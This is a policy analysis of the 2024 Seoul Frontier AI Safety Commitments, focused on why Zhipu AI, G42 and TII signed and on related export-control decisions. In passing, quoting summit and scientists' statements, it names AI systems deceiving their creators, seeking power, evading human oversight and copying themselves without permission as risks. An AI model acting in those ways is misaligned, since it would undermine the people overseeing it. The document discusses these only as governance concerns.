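# Chinese and Gulf AI developers and the Seoul safety commitments

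## What did the companies promise at Seoul, and who signed?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge by AI developers. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced it on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen companies and institutes as signatories. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would identify, measure and limit the severe risks of its most capable models. Each also promised to withhold a model or stop developing it if those risks could not be reduced enough. Most of the signatories were American. One, Zhipu AI, was Chinese, and two, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), were from Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates.

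Those three names may be evidence of norm diffusion, political scientists' term for the spread of a standard of behaviour from the actors who first held it to others. A Chinese signature beside OpenAI's looks like diffusion between rival blocs, but it could also be a case of borrowed wording. Chinese industry later wrote its own safety commitments, in December 2024 and July 2025, which complicates the question. Answering it requires first establishing what the signatories of the pledge (the "Seoul commitments" for short) undertook to do.

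### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The UK convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), twenty-eight countries and the European Union acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. China and the UAE were among them.

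Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published safety policies a few days before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where participants pressed other developers to follow, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Several participants also suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. The Seoul commitments turned the seven Western companies' practice into a shared promise with a deadline, but did not take up the suggestion of a legal footing.

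The Seoul summit followed six months later. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired a virtual session of leaders on 21 May 2024, and ministers met the next day. France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025. South Korea co-hosted the summit that produced the pledge, and two of the sixteen signatories were Korean, so "Western-convened" is only roughly accurate as a description of the series. Ramage (2024), in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, described South Korea as an important facilitator of international discussion on AI.

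### The eight paragraphs

The text is about two pages long, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a full archive copy. It opens by committing signatories to publish their safety frameworks by the summit in France, which began on 10 February 2025. A month after that date, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed that G42 had published its framework and that Zhipu and TII had not yet done so. The signatories also affirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm) and protecting unreleased model weights (the trained parameters that make a model work) against theft.

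The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a developer that trails the leaders can argue that it has never built a frontier model and has nothing to assess. That argument is a weaker reason for not producing a safety framework, because the signatories promised to produce one by a set date.

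Eight numbered paragraphs follow, under three "outcomes". The first outcome, on managing risk, takes up five of them.

Under Paragraph I, companies promise to assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work, foreseeable misuse and, as appropriate, outside evaluations.

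Under paragraph II, each company sets risk thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless the company reduces it. The company has to explain how it chose each threshold and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. It also has to check whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so. A threshold may be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or where the model is used, so long as someone can assess whether a model has breached it. Companies should take advice from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and the thresholds should align with international agreements that those governments have joined. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China.

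Under paragraph III, companies must explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or securing unreleased weights. Under paragraph IV, they must have a process ready for when a model reaches a threshold, and may continue developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Paragraph V requires them to keep investing in meeting the preceding commitments and to take account of emerging standards.

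The second outcome, accountability, has a single paragraph, VI, on internal governance: roles, responsibilities and enough resources. The third outcome, transparency, has two. Under paragraph VII, companies publish how they are carrying out the first six paragraphs, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. A Chinese developer could therefore comply in good faith while telling Beijing things that it tells nobody abroad, though it has to make the framework itself public. Under paragraph VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework, so a company could comply by writing that no outsiders take part.

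The stop commitment drew most of the attention. In the UK government's press release announcing the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the stop commitment but said regulation would have to accompany a voluntary promise. The commitment has no force without the thresholds in paragraph II. Each company sets its own threshold, measures its own model against it and judges whether its safeguards suffice. If a company never defines a threshold, the commitment never requires it to stop, so the published framework matters much more than the signature.

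### An open-weight model under paragraphs I to IV

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it. The commitments contain no clause on such models, although participants at Bletchley had debated whether the models pose particular risks. The gap mattered in practice from the first day, when TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, used the announcement of the pledge to call her institute "committed to open source its large language models", and Meta's Nick Clegg used it to praise the openly released Llama 3.

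Suppose that a firm has trained a frontier model and wants to put the weights online, and that its main worry is help with biological weapons. (The figures here are invented.)

Under Paragraph I, the firm tests the model on 100 hard laboratory questions before release. With its refusals in place, the model gives usable answers to 5. But the firm can foresee that someone will download the weights and train the refusals away, so it does the same to a copy of the model, which gives usable answers to 65.

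For paragraph II, the firm needs a published threshold to compare with that number. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that most existing frameworks describe dangerous levels of capability and compare them with test results. Suppose this firm set its threshold at 60 out of 100, which the stripped copy exceeds. It chose that level because its outside biologists thought such a model could help a person with little training past the steps where such projects usually fail. The firm has published that reasoning, along with an example of what such a person could do with the model's help.

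Paragraph III is harder to meet for a company that releases its model's weights. The text's two examples of mitigations are of little use to such a company. Users can retrain the model to undo changes to its behaviour, and security for unreleased weights no longer applies once they are released. A competitor that runs the same model on its own servers could count filtering requests, checking who its customers are and watching for abuse as mitigations. The open-weight firm has to act before release, either by removing the dangerous material from the training data and training again, or by keeping the weights and selling access.

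The firm then decides, under paragraph IV, whether and how to release the model. If the retrained model answers only 40 questions after someone strips its refusals, the firm may judge the remaining risk tolerable and publish the weights. If it still answers 62, the firm keeps the weights private, though a hosted version may be acceptable if its safeguards are good enough. If nothing brings the risk below the threshold, the firm does not deploy the model in any form and stops developing it.

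The firm makes this decision only once, because it can switch off a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall files from other people's computers. A careful developer would therefore leave a margin for better retraining methods that may appear later. The commitments do not require that margin. Another firm could set its threshold at 90, explain why, and release the model that scored 65 without breaking its commitments.

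### What the text leaves out

The last possibility exists because there is no common threshold, and each company sets its own under the commitments. In a separate statement on 22 May, ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify shared thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* conflated the two when it reported that the companies would keep risks below "specific agreed-upon thresholds", to be settled before Paris.

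Signatories show that they have kept their commitments by publishing a document about them, and no outside body is responsible for checking it. There is also no penalty for breaking the commitments. The UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records one change to the list of signatories since May 2024, the addition of new names on 7 February 2025. No signatory has been removed for missing the deadline.

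Jamie Moles, a manager at the security firm ExtraHop, told Infosecurity Magazine that the pledge felt like "a classic case of empty promises", and complained of vague words such as "trustworthy" and "ethical". Paragraphs II and IV are much more specific than that criticism suggests. The record since Bletchley was a better reason for doubt, because developers had begun to slip on voluntary promises before any Chinese or Gulf company made one. Four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

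Supporters of the pledge were counting on companies to care about their reputations. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That requires people to read the frameworks. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, called the pledge close to the best one could hope for, but said that people pay almost no attention to what such documents contain or whether companies follow them. Both views seem right, which suggests that the pledge would work best on companies with attentive critics, and in 2024 those were mostly American.

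### The signatories

Twenty organisations have signed, sixteen at Seoul and four more by 7 February 2025, the last Friday before the Paris summit.

| Home country | Signed on 21 May 2024 | Added on 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | none |
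| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | none |
| Canada | Cohere | none |
| France | Mistral AI | none |

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists nine of the original sixteen companies as participants in the earlier agreement on testing at Bletchley. The seven newcomers were Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung, TII and Zhipu. Only IBM is American, so the additions at Seoul mainly widened the group's geographic range.

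The same summit produced a second company pledge that is easily confused with the first. Fourteen firms, six of them Korean, joined the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024) on 22 May. It covers innovation and fair access as well as safety, but includes no thresholds or stop commitment. No Chinese or Gulf company joined it.

**Zhipu AI** is a Beijing developer that grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM family of models. Its registered name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, and it has called itself Z.ai abroad since 2025. Its controlling shareholders are its founder, Tang Jie, and its chairman, Liu Debing, according to the finance site Caproasia. Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi have also invested, MLex (2025) reported. In the year it signed, Zhipu lost 2.96 billion yuan on revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) and spent seven times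 its revenue on research and development, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Roughly 85 per cent of that revenue came from installing models on customers' own premises. Zhipu was still the second-largest Chinese developer of general-purpose models by revenue, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised on its Hong Kong listing of January 2026. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported that the offer price valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion).

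**G42** is a privately held technology group in Abu Dhabi that builds AI models and data centres. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the company is closely tied to the state. G42's best-known model in 2024 was Jais, a language model for Arabic and English. In the announcement, the company's technology chief, Kiril Evtimov, promised "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance".

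**TII** is a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government rather than a company, and the organisers of the Bletchley summit listed it under academia and civil society. It makes the Falcon models. When TII signed, the largest Falcon model had 180 billion parameters, making it one of the biggest models that anyone could download.

### What the governments signed

Governments did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They had documents of their own, and the lists of names differ.

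| Document | China | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | yes | yes |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | no | no |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | no | no |
| Seoul Statement of Intent on safety science, 21 May 2024 | no | no |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | no | yes |

The United States, nine of its close partners and the European Union backed both the Seoul Declaration and the Statement of Intent. The same eleven had backed the testing statement at Bletchley, so this group of governments had not grown, although the group of companies had. In the declaration, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces with the other texts, leaders "welcome" their own Statement of Intent but only "note" the companies' commitments.

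The Ministerial Statement had more signatories, twenty-seven countries and the EU, and the UAE was among them. Ministers gave two examples of AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. These were meaningfully helping non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China sent officials, academics and companies to Seoul and took part in the ministers' discussion but did not sign, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* shows.

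This difference carries over into the companies' pledge because paragraph II says thresholds should align with agreements that the home government has joined. G42 and TII can use the ministers' two examples as a guide. Zhipu has only the looser language of Bletchley and any binding treaties China belongs to, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. The practical effect may be slight, since it is unclear whether a non-binding statement counts as an "international agreement." Either way, Zhipu's signature does not mean that the Chinese government has endorsed the pledge.

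Zhipu was also not the obvious Chinese company to sign at Seoul. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Alibaba and Tencent, but not Zhipu, among the confirmed attendees at Bletchley six months earlier, yet neither Alibaba nor Tencent signed.

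## Why did Zhipu sign when most Chinese developers did not?

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reported that the creators of the pledge approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit because they had realised it needed support from developers in the world's second AI power. Only Zhipu agreed to sign. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, did not name the other companies or report their answers, but said their absence was not necessarily due to a lack of interest.

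So Zhipu signed when at least some of its competitors declined, but it is not known whether Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or DeepSeek were among those that declined. DeepSeek may never have been invited, since few people abroad had heard of it before January 2025.

The hosts had good reason to want a Chinese company to sign. On the day of the announcement, a spokesperson for the UK's technology ministry told Computer Weekly that the commitments "set a precedent for global standards on AI safety" by including companies from China, the UAE, Europe and the US. The ministry could not have mentioned China without Zhipu. A tenth American company would have added little to the list, so Zhipu probably gained more attention by signing than any other start-up did.

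Zhipu appears never to have given a full public reason for signing, in Chinese or in English, whereas executives of G42 and TII supplied quotations for the British announcement. The South China Morning Post's *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* covered the summit but not Zhipu's motives. Any account of those motives is therefore an inference from what Zhipu's leaders signed and said on other occasions, and from what the company tells its investors.

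### The views of Zhipu's leaders

Ten weeks before Seoul, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement that was stricter than the pledge. It came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series about extreme risks from AI. They called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The series' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists Zhang as a signatory alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the statement from the next meeting, held in Venice that September. Its signatories called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for stronger safety guarantees for advanced systems.

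These signatures are the best available evidence about Zhipu's motives, mainly because of their dates. Zhang took a public position on red lines before the Seoul pledge existed, and Tang took a similar one less than four months after it.

ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, signed the same Beijing statement as Zhang, but ByteDance did not sign the Seoul commitments. Concern about extreme risks among a company's senior people was evidently not enough to make the company sign. Rank may explain the difference, since Zhang, as chief executive, could commit his company, while Li signed only for himself.

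Zhang went further in October 2025 by signing the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the statement on 22 October. According to RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025), the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable and the public supports it. The institute named Zhang in its newsletter among the AI company executives who had signed.

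It was surprising for Zhang, the head of Zhipu, to endorse this, because he was asking for a ban on something not far beyond what his company is trying to build. Zhipu's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) sets the goal of building models that equal or outdo people at tasks ranging from reasoning to using tools. Zhipu's lawyers at Linklaters describe artificial general intelligence as the company's ultimate goal.

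Zhipu's chief executive may have thought the ban would not affect the company for a long time, so he could support it without giving up next year's products. Three weeks before the statement came out, at the launch of the company's GLM-4.6 model, he said superintelligence was too vague a concept to give a date for. He thought it might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass humans only in some respects, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030* (2025).

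The subject does not seem to have been dangerous for him at home either. In February 2026 the state newspaper China Daily ran *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview about the same open letter, in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences explained why safety should come first. The newspaper noted that the views were not necessarily its own, but it subtitled the interview "Better slow than sorry".

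The October signature came seventeen months after Seoul, so it cannot prove what Zhang was thinking in May 2024. But it weakens the argument that his signature in Beijing was a one-off courtesy to the visiting scientists.

But the company's own account of its safety work makes it harder to explain the pledge by its leaders' beliefs. The sections of the *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* on ethics and information security cover personal data, illegal content, algorithm reviews and a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms. Zhipu's "red lines" in these sections rule out uses of its technology, such as lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance that infringes on citizens' privacy. Of the dangers in the Beijing statement, the two sections mention only cyberattacks, and not models that copy themselves or deceive their developers. If Zhang and Tang signed international statements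 because they feared losing control of AI, these parts of the company's reporting did not reflect that fear two years later.

### The Tsinghua connection

Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua University's computer science department and still works closely with it, and Tang is a professor there. Tsinghua academics were also central to the Beijing meeting. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both at Tsinghua, had convened the first of the dialogues in October 2023 with Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Yao and Zhang both signed the Beijing statement, as did Xue Lan, another Tsinghua dean.

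Through these people, Zhipu's leaders already had contact with Western researchers close to the summits, such as Bengio. The organisers could easily have found someone at Zhipu who understood AI safety and took it seriously. But this explanation remains conjecture, because nobody has documented an invitation made through these contacts. The connection is also not unique to Zhipu, since Ya-Qin Zhang is a former president of Baidu, which did not sign.

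The Beijing meeting may also have reassured Zhipu about its own government's attitude. On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. By the organisers' own account, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though this did not commit them to anything. Still, a chief executive who had signed the statement and seen no objection from officials would have had less reason than most to worry about signing a milder document in Seoul.

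### Customers, investors and the price of signing

The commercial explanation is that Zhipu wanted foreign customers and investors to trust it. NCC Group, a British security firm, commented in *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI development* that the pledge would help signatories in general keep their customers' confidence. Zhipu was losing a lot of money in 2024 and needed customers and capital.

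There is little evidence that this motivated Zhipu in particular, and most of it dates from after the signing. By September 2025, Zhang was telling reporters that overseas revenue was growing, according to Reuters. Linklaters reports that Zhipu raised about HK$4.35 billion in its Hong Kong listing in January 2026, but that was twenty months after the Seoul commitments. No customer or investor is on record as asking about the pledge.

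The ethics and security sections of Zhipu's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report*, published under the Hong Kong exchange's rules, do not mention the Seoul commitments. If Zhipu had signed to impress investors, it would have been natural to mention them there. The sections cite China's ethical norms for AI and its interim measures on generative AI, and present a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A purchasing department can check a certificate, so it is more useful for sales than a summit promise.

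Zhipu's prospectus offers slightly more support for the commercial explanation. The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations* described the company as positioning itself around international AI safety standards. But The Biggish is a minor site, and it does not link those standards to the Seoul pledge.

The 2026 report does not mention the Seoul pledge. Zhipu may simply have followed the exchange's disclosure code, which has no heading for summit pledges. Or it may have preferred not to mention the pledge because it had missed its deadline for publishing a safety framework.

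Signing also required little of Zhipu. The company would set its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise it for breaking them. NCC Group observed that the pledge matched what most frontier developers already did. These light requirements help explain why a loss-making start-up could sign. But they were just as light for every other company the organisers approached, so they do not explain why Alibaba, with far more staff to write a safety framework, did not sign.

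The most plausible account is that Zhipu's chief executive already agreed with the idea behind the pledge and had the authority to act on it, and that signing required so little of the company that he did not have to persuade many people. A wish for foreign business probably helped. Only his earlier agreement with the idea is supported by evidence from before the summit.

### Why the others stayed away

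Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek do not appear to have explained their absence either. Singer's article offers two explanations, a need for a home-grown version of the commitments and a dislike of red lines. Beijing's own behaviour suggests a third, caution about promises organised by foreign governments.

**Caution about foreign-led pledges** may have kept other Chinese developers from signing, though this is conjecture with some circumstantial support. The Chinese government signed the declaration at Bletchley but none of the government documents at Seoul, and a company that followed the government's lead would not have signed either. Alibaba and Tencent also have much larger businesses than Zhipu, so they would have more to lose if a regulator took offence.

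Zhipu does not seem to have suffered for signing. In November 2025, two weeks after the superintelligence statement appeared, Zhipu's GLM model won an award at the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government backs. Developers deciding whether to sign in May 2024 could not have known this would happen.

Zhipu's ownership also suggests that the large companies had no strong objection to the pledge. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi had invested in Zhipu, and The Hindu also named Meituan as a backer. None of the four signed, but none is known to have tried to stop Zhipu. This is weak evidence, because a minority shareholder may have no say in such a decision.

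**The need for a home-grown version** is a better-supported explanation. Singer argues that an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if people can trace it to Chinese roots, so China often launches a domestic project before joining an international one. His example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing launched two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. On this view, Chinese companies could not comfortably sign a British and Korean text in May 2024 because no Chinese equivalent existed yet.

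The order of later events fits this explanation. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a domestic pledge with wording similar, and in places identical, to that of the Seoul commitments. On 28 January 2025, Singer wrote that more Chinese companies might now join the Seoul commitments around the Paris summit, and two joined ten days later.

That is a decent result for a prediction, but the full list of domestic signatories gives it less support. Of the seventeen companies that signed at home, only Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed the Seoul commitments. The other fourteen had a Chinese version and still did not sign the Seoul one, so for them the domestic pledge looks more like a substitute for the foreign one than a step towards it. The documents show the sequence and the shared wording, but Singer is inferring that the absence of a Chinese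 text kept companies away in May 2024.

**Dislike of red lines** is a conjectured reason for not signing. Singer notes that the Seoul commitments centre on thresholds that a developer must not cross, while the Chinese commitments put more weight on data and infrastructure security. He suggests that red lines could have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after the damage done by its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. This explanation concerns the government's attitude, and Singer quotes no company that objected to red lines.

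In the Beijing statement of March 2024, Chinese scientists and executives asked for red lines far stricter than anything in the Seoul text. This challenges the explanation but does not refute it, because people who sign as individuals can take stricter positions than their employers. A company may also worry less about setting its own red line than about a government later making it a rule. But this too is a guess, and if the worry was common, it did not stop Zhipu from signing.

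The organisers may not have thought of DeepSeek, which was a small and obscure company in May 2024. That would not explain why it has stayed off the list since becoming famous.

### MiniMax and 01.AI

MiniMax and 01.AI signed the domestic pledge about two months before they joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025. MLex reported that MiniMax, which is backed by Alibaba and Tencent, makes chatbots that play characters and models that handle text, images and other media. 01.AI specialises in open-weight language models. Its founder, the Taiwanese investor Kai-Fu Lee, is a former Google and Microsoft executive.

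Neither company's reasons are on record, and the British technology ministry did not answer MLex's questions about the additions. The timing supports Singer's argument about domestic cover, since both companies waited until a Chinese text existed. It also shows how lightly signatories could treat the Paris deadline. The two companies joined on a Friday with safety frameworks due on Monday, so each had either written one already or was not much worried about being late.

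All three Chinese signatories are start-ups, and none of the big internet companies has joined. A reasonable explanation is that start-ups have more to gain from appearing on a list beside Google and OpenAI, and have smaller businesses at home to put at risk. But this doesn't explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot, another start-up with Alibaba's backing, haven't signed.

As of June 2026, four months after the New Delhi summit, the UK government's page for the pledge showed no new names since the additions on the eve of the Paris summit. Singer had hoped that Paris would bring enough Chinese companies into the Seoul commitments to form an international consensus among developers, but only three had signed by the time the summit ended.

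### What the Entity List did to the incentive

In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed, the United States put it on the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply controlled technology to organisations on this list, which the government usually refuses. The Biggish attributed the listing to alleged military ties. It reported that the listing limited Zhipu's expansion in the West and that the company was turning to Southeast Asia and the Middle East, where it sells servers with its models already installed.

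The designation concerned military ties, not the Seoul commitments, and a safety pledge would not have settled that dispute. But other Chinese companies could easily see that signing had not protected Zhipu from American trade restrictions. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the American developers' safety pledge in May, and it was under those restrictions by the following January.

Zhipu failed to publish its framework by the Paris summit a few weeks later. Being put on the list may have contributed, since a company that has just lost much of its chance of doing business in America has less reason to publish a document mainly for American and European readers. However, there is no evidence that Zhipu reasoned this way, and TII missed the same deadline without being on the list.

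MiniMax and 01.AI are a better test of whether the designation deterred companies, because they joined within weeks of it. It did not deter either of them. They may have hoped that a reputation for safety would help them avoid being designated as Zhipu was, or they may have decided to join before January.

It did not cut Zhipu off from capital either. In July 2026 the company raised a further US$4 billion by selling new shares in Hong Kong, according to Linklaters. Zhipu still had some reason to look responsible in its remaining foreign markets, since governments and companies in Southeast Asia and the Gulf also want to know whether a supplier's models are safe. But it lost most of the benefit it could have hoped for in the United States.

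Zhang signed the superintelligence statement nine months after the designation, when an American non-profit's approval could no longer open the American market to his company. Interest in American business alone does not easily explain that decision. It suggests that he believed at least some of the statement, although his company had still not produced the document it promised at Seoul.

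## Why did G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute sign?

On 9 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of a House of Representatives committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. The department added Zhipu to the list a year later, but not G42. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then. By July 2026 American firms could sell G42 their most advanced AI chips without a licence. The obvious suspicion is that G42 signed to help secure the chips. That explanation fits TII less well, because it is a state research institute best known for giving its models away, and the American complaints were about G42.

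### G42 chooses a side

Until late 2023 G42 did business with both China and the United States. It bought servers for its data centres from Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker blacklisted by the United States, and owned $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. It also had agreements with Microsoft and OpenAI. *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) reports that American officials feared China was using G42 to spy on the United States, and might obtain advanced AI technology and Americans' genetic data through the company. In November, Gordon (2023) reported that the Biden administration was pushing G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies.

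G42 gave way within weeks. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December that it would phase out Huawei hardware. He said that to deepen its relationship with American partners, G42 "simply cannot do much more" with its Chinese ones. He added that the Chinese companies weren't leaders in AI, so G42 may have lost less by leaving them than it seemed.

Gallagher wrote his letter a month after that announcement, so the promise to leave Huawei evidently did not satisfy him. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) alleged that Xiao belonged to a network of companies that supported the Chinese military. It also said that doing business with G42 exposed Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI to Chinese theft.

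G42 went on to sell its Chinese investments. Its $10 billion investment arm, 42XFund, announced that it had "divested from all its investments in China", according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that G42 was giving up these stakes for assured access to American technology such as Nvidia's chips. Lim (2024) cites that report in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* and describes the sales as still under way in June.

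### Microsoft's investment and its conditions

On 16 April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). G42 would move its data platform and other important systems to Microsoft's cloud.

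The deal came with an unusual contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement was between the two companies, which developed it in close consultation with both governments. Microsoft (2024) called it a binding agreement to apply best practices for the "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI". The companies also agreed to follow American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei* cites a New York Times report that the deal restricted the technology Microsoft shared with G42 and required G42 to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

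In a press release, G42 wrote that it and Microsoft, a large investor in the company, were committing to "world-leading standards in AI safety and security". It signed the Seoul commitments five weeks later. By then it had made a binding promise about responsible AI, which Microsoft backed and the American government had helped to shape. A voluntary pledge on the same general subject would have added little to the assurances Washington already had. It would also have been easy to sign, since G42 had just agreed to something stricter.

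Microsoft may have suggested that G42 sign. Microsoft had published its own safety policy before Bletchley and also signed at Seoul, and its president was joining G42's board. No source documents such a suggestion, but this explanation requires fewer assumptions than the idea that G42 planned to win over American officials by committing to thresholds for dangerous models.

Those officials seem to have been interested in things other than the Seoul pledge. On 24 June, a month after Seoul, the White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called Microsoft's partnership with G42 a "positive development" because it offered an alternative to Huawei. He wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where the United States had a strong military or economic presence. Lim's account of his remarks does not mention the pledge. On 11 July, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese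 Communist Party, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Michael McCaul, asked the administration for a classified briefing because they were still worried about G42 after it had signed.

### The chip decisions of 2025 and 2026

American companies design the most advanced AI chips, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls their export. The Biden administration made the export rules much stricter to stop the chips from reaching China through third countries. Emirati officials led by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, spent Biden's last two years in office lobbying for better access to them.

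In May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation in AI and semiconductors, and a five-gigawatt AI campus in the UAE was announced during President Trump's visit that month. Late in the year, the Trump administration approved exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to the country (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

G42 had published its safety framework in February 2025, three months before the May agreement. The framework might therefore have helped, but American officials have since given other reasons for their decisions. They explained these most fully in a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which allows G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, to receive advanced chips without a licence. The department justified the UAE's new status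 by its military partnership with the United States, its help during the American campaign against Iran, its trade and investment, and its controls on the re-export of sensitive goods. The notice does not mention the Seoul commitments, G42's framework or dangerous capabilities in AI models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), gives similar reasons. It adds that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure.

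Eight American companies and their subsidiaries may receive the chips in the UAE without a licence: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Apple and Oracle never signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic signed but is not on the list, although it may have had no plans for data centres in the UAE. The department also intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, another Emirati company that did not sign. Other companies can apply, and the department will judge them case by case on American security and foreign policy interests, including their "compliance capabilities and track record", which presumably refers to compliance with export controls.

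One voluntary promise by G42, about hardware, does seem to have mattered to American officials. In February 2026 the company announced a framework for securing the American chips in its data centres. The next day Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, praised it before a House committee as a possible model for how a large company could voluntarily use "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications". These would let American officials check where the chips were and who was using them. They would not prevent a developer from releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

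If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply for permission to keep their status. This condition appears in the explanatory part of the notice, not in the regulation itself, which provides only that their authorisation expires on that date unless the department gives further notice.

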